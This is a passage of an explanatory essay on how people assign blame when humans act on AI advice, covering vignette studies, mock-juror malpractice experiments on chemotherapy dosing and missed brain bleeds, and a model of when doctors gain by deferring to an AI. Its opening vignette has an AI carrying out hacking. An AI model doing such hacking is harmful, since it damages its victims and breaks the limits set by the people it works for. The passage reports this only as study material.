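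In Study 4, where the AI again did the hacking, Carro and Lagnado added the company that developed it. When Henry had given only the innocent goal and the developer had not tested the system properly, his average blame rating fell from 50 to 36 and his causality rating from 51 to 38, even though in the new story he also went shopping and left the AI unsupervised. The developer's blame rating was 82. The AI's ratings did not change significantly. Its blame rating fell slightly, and the researchers found no reliable difference between that fall and Henry's.

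Adding a developer to the story made almost no difference to Henry's blame when he had ordered the hacking himself. A doctor or lawyer who acted in good faith might therefore benefit from evidence that a developer was careless, but the researchers did not add a developer to the story in which the human acts.

Carro and Lagnado argue that their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because participants kept blaming humans even when an AI played the leading part. The results show that people find someone to blame, which Matthias can accept. He claims that the blame may be undeserved, and surveys of whom people blame cannot settle that.

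### Advice as an excuse

Advice can reduce blame when the executor's motives are less obviously bad. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, participants judged a car crash in which the driver, unlike Henry, had not set out to harm anyone. They rated the driver about half a standard deviation less responsible if the car's AI assistant had been active than if it had been switched off. They rated the assistant almost a full standard deviation more responsible if it had been active.

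In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), Leib, Köbis and Soraperra used real money instead of ratings alone. Some participants decided whether to behave selfishly or generously after reading advice from an AI, from a human, or no advice at all. Other participants then saw these decisions and could spend some of their own money to punish the people who had made them.

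In one experiment, people who behaved selfishly received a milder punishment if the advice had encouraged selfishness, and a harsher one if it had encouraged generosity, than if they had received no advice. The punishment did not depend on whether the advice came from an AI or a human, although evaluators considered selfish people more responsible when they had followed an AI. This experiment differs from one about honest mistakes because selfish people know that they are being selfish.

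Executors also judge themselves. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and software left six, four, two or one available, blocking the rest as unsafe. Participants had seven seconds to choose an available action or reject them all. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

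People with a single available action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else. They also felt that they had contributed less to it and had known less. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. The single-action group could veto the action but did so in only about 3% of decisions, probably because rejecting it would not have saved the drone. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice. A doctor who sees one AI recommendation is in a better position if she can think of another treatment herself. If she can't, she may feel that she never had a decision to make, even if the patient's family thinks she did.

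### Mock jurors and a chemotherapy dose

Few malpractice cases about medical AI have reached a verdict, so researchers ask members of the public to judge short accounts of imaginary cases. An early example, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), tested the concern that doctors would avoid unusual AI advice because the law favours accepted care.

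In the survey's scenario, a hospital's AI recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high. The doctor accepts the recommendation or gives the other dose, and the choice harms the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. The researchers ran the survey in March 2020 and analysed the answers of 1,356 American adults.

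In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, not lay jurors.

| Participants | Followed AI, standard dose | Followed AI, unusual dose | Rejected AI, standard dose | Rejected AI, unusual dose |
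|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 5.09 | 4.55 | 3.87 |
| American adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.16 | 5.03 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.80 | 4.94 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | about 6.1 | 5.79 | 5.31 |

The column headings give the dose the patient received. In the 2020 survey, participants scored a doctor 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended the dose the doctor gave than if it had recommended the other one, whether the dose given was standard or unusual. Giving the standard dose instead of the unusual one raised the score less, by 0.68 points, whether or not the doctor followed the AI.

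Every choice led to harm, so the AI's advice was bad when doctors followed it and would apparently have been better than their own choice when they rejected it. Participants judged the doctors who followed the advice more leniently.

In the American replication, the AI's support raised ratings by only 0.42 points and the standard dose by 0.29. Public attitudes may have changed, or the samples may have differed in other ways. The lowest American average in the later survey, 4.74, was still on the reasonable side of the scale's midpoint. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, accepting and rejecting its advice received statistically equivalent ratings in all three later samples.

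Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that doctors have a strong incentive to follow an AI that recommends standard care. The direction of the effect is consistent, but "strong" is hard to justify from a difference of 0.71 points among the Americans. The experiment also used a single story about one cancer drug, and the patient came to harm in every version. A doctor deciding what to do also has to consider how likely each choice is to cause harm.

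### Mock jurors and a missed brain bleed

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues reported a larger effect in NEJM AI in 2025. Their 1,334 participants read about a radiologist whose patient was suing him for missing an abnormality, which was a brain bleed for 652 participants and cancer for the other 682. Participants then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

Each person read one of five versions. Two of them disclosed the AI's error rates. A false omission rate of 1% means that one in every 100 scans the AI clears does contain an abnormality. A false discovery rate of 50% means that half the scans it flags are normal. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of participants who sided with the patient:

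| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in the story | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| Also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| Also missed it, with a 1% false omission rate disclosed | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| Found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| Found it, with a 50% false discovery rate disclosed | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist was not clearly protected when the AI had also missed the bleed, since the difference between 50.0% and 56.3% could easily be chance. But when the AI had found the bleed, the share of jurors against him rose by almost 17 points. The AI's success showed that the bleed was detectable. A juror could reasonably take that as evidence that a careful radiologist would have seen it, so the increase was not necessarily a penalty for disobeying a machine.

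Disclosing the AI's error rates helped the radiologist considerably in the bleed case and less in the cancer case. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic and become more sympathetic to radiologists when they learn that it makes mistakes.

That reaction may be too generous to a radiologist who dismissed a correct warning. Even with a false discovery rate of 50%, a flagged scan has a one-in-two chance of showing a real bleed. If bleeds are otherwise uncommon, the flag is a very good reason to look again.

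*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (Nature Health, March 2026) describes an experiment by some of the same researchers on whether looking again helps a radiologist in court. All 282 participants read about a case in which an AI correctly flagged a brain scan but the radiologist still found no bleeding. The patient then received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage.

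Participants judged a radiologist who either read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, or read it twice, first without the AI and then with it. After a single read, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) found a breach of duty, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) after two reads. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the rate after two reads is almost the same as when no AI is involved.

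The radiologist made the same mistake and ignored the same correct warning in both versions, so participants were responding to how he had reached his decision. The experiment doesn't show whether they valued that he looked twice or that he formed his own opinion before seeing the AI's. A hospital that wanted to save time would need to know which, because forming an opinion first might take only one full read and a short reconsideration.

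### Does it pay to defer?

If jurors punish a doctor more for rejecting good advice from an AI than for following bad advice from it, a doctor who wants to protect herself has a reason to defer to the AI. That reason gets stronger as the difference in punishment grows.

Suppose a doctor disagrees with an AI and thinks it is right with probability q. If she follows wrong advice and the patient comes to harm, she has a probability a of receiving the blame. If she rejects right advice with the same result, the probability is b. Following the AI therefore exposes her to blame with probability (1 − q)a, and rejecting it with probability qb. Rejecting is safer for her only if

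q < a/(a + b).

If a and b are equal, she should reject the advice whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. This is also best for the patient if both mistakes would do the same harm. Suppose instead that a is 50% and b is 75%. The threshold falls to 40%, so she protects herself by following the AI unless she is more than 60% sure that it is wrong. If she is 55% sure, rejecting the advice is better for the patient, but she has about a 34% chance of being blamed if she rejects it and about a 28% chance if she follows it.

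With these numbers, the incentive changes her decision only when she is between 50% and 60% sure that the AI is wrong. To make her follow advice that she is 90% sure is wrong, b would have to be more than nine times a. The gaps in the mock-juror studies are far smaller. The studies support the idea that blame pushes doctors towards the AI's advice in close cases, but not that it makes their right to refuse useless.

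The values of 50% and 75% resemble the results for the missed brain bleed, but that experiment did not compare following and rejecting the same advice. In every version, the radiologist reported that the scan was clear. When the AI flagged a bleed, he could have reported one too, but nobody asked the participants how they would judge him if the bleed turned out to be a false alarm. A patient who has an unnecessary second scan is less likely to sue than one with brain damage.

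The radiology results therefore suggest that radiologists have an incentive to accept the AI's alarms, but not all its advice. When the AI clears a scan but the radiologist suspects a bleed, he has a reason to be cautious and overrule it. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird says that radiologists feel pressure to go along with AI because a patient's lawyers can use it against them if they disagree and are wrong. He adds that patients then go through the anxiety and discomfort of further tests, and everyone pays through higher healthcare costs. In a suspected stroke, a false alarm could also keep a patient from getting a drug he needs.

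The chemotherapy experiments do compare accepting and rejecting the same advice. They support the incentive when the AI recommends the standard dose, but the later surveys found no meaningful difference when it recommended the unusual one. The German adults rated rejection slightly higher in that case, though the difference was not statistically significant.

A doctor's behaviour also depends on what she expects a jury to do, which may differ from what it would do. In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, physicians worried about the legal risk when their own assessment did not match an AI's. One psychiatrist expected the doctor to be blamed for trusting the machine if a patient then died by suicide. Doctors who fear blame whether they follow or reject an AI have no clear reason to defer to it, but they may prefer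 not to use it at all.

Double reading could reduce the incentive, since the radiologist who read the scan twice fared about as well as one without AI. However, it takes more time, and a radiologist could do the first read carelessly to create a favourable record. The experiment did not test whether two reads help a radiologist who agrees with an AI that missed the bleed.

The incentive to accept or reject an AI's advice also depends on which mistakes leave a record. A hospital's records may show that a radiologist dismissed an AI's warning about a scan, which gives the patient's lawyer strong evidence. Lawyers have more to fear from accepting a chatbot's bad citations than from rejecting its good ones, because an opponent can find an invented case in a brief but can't tell from the brief that the lawyer ignored a real precedent the chatbot suggested.
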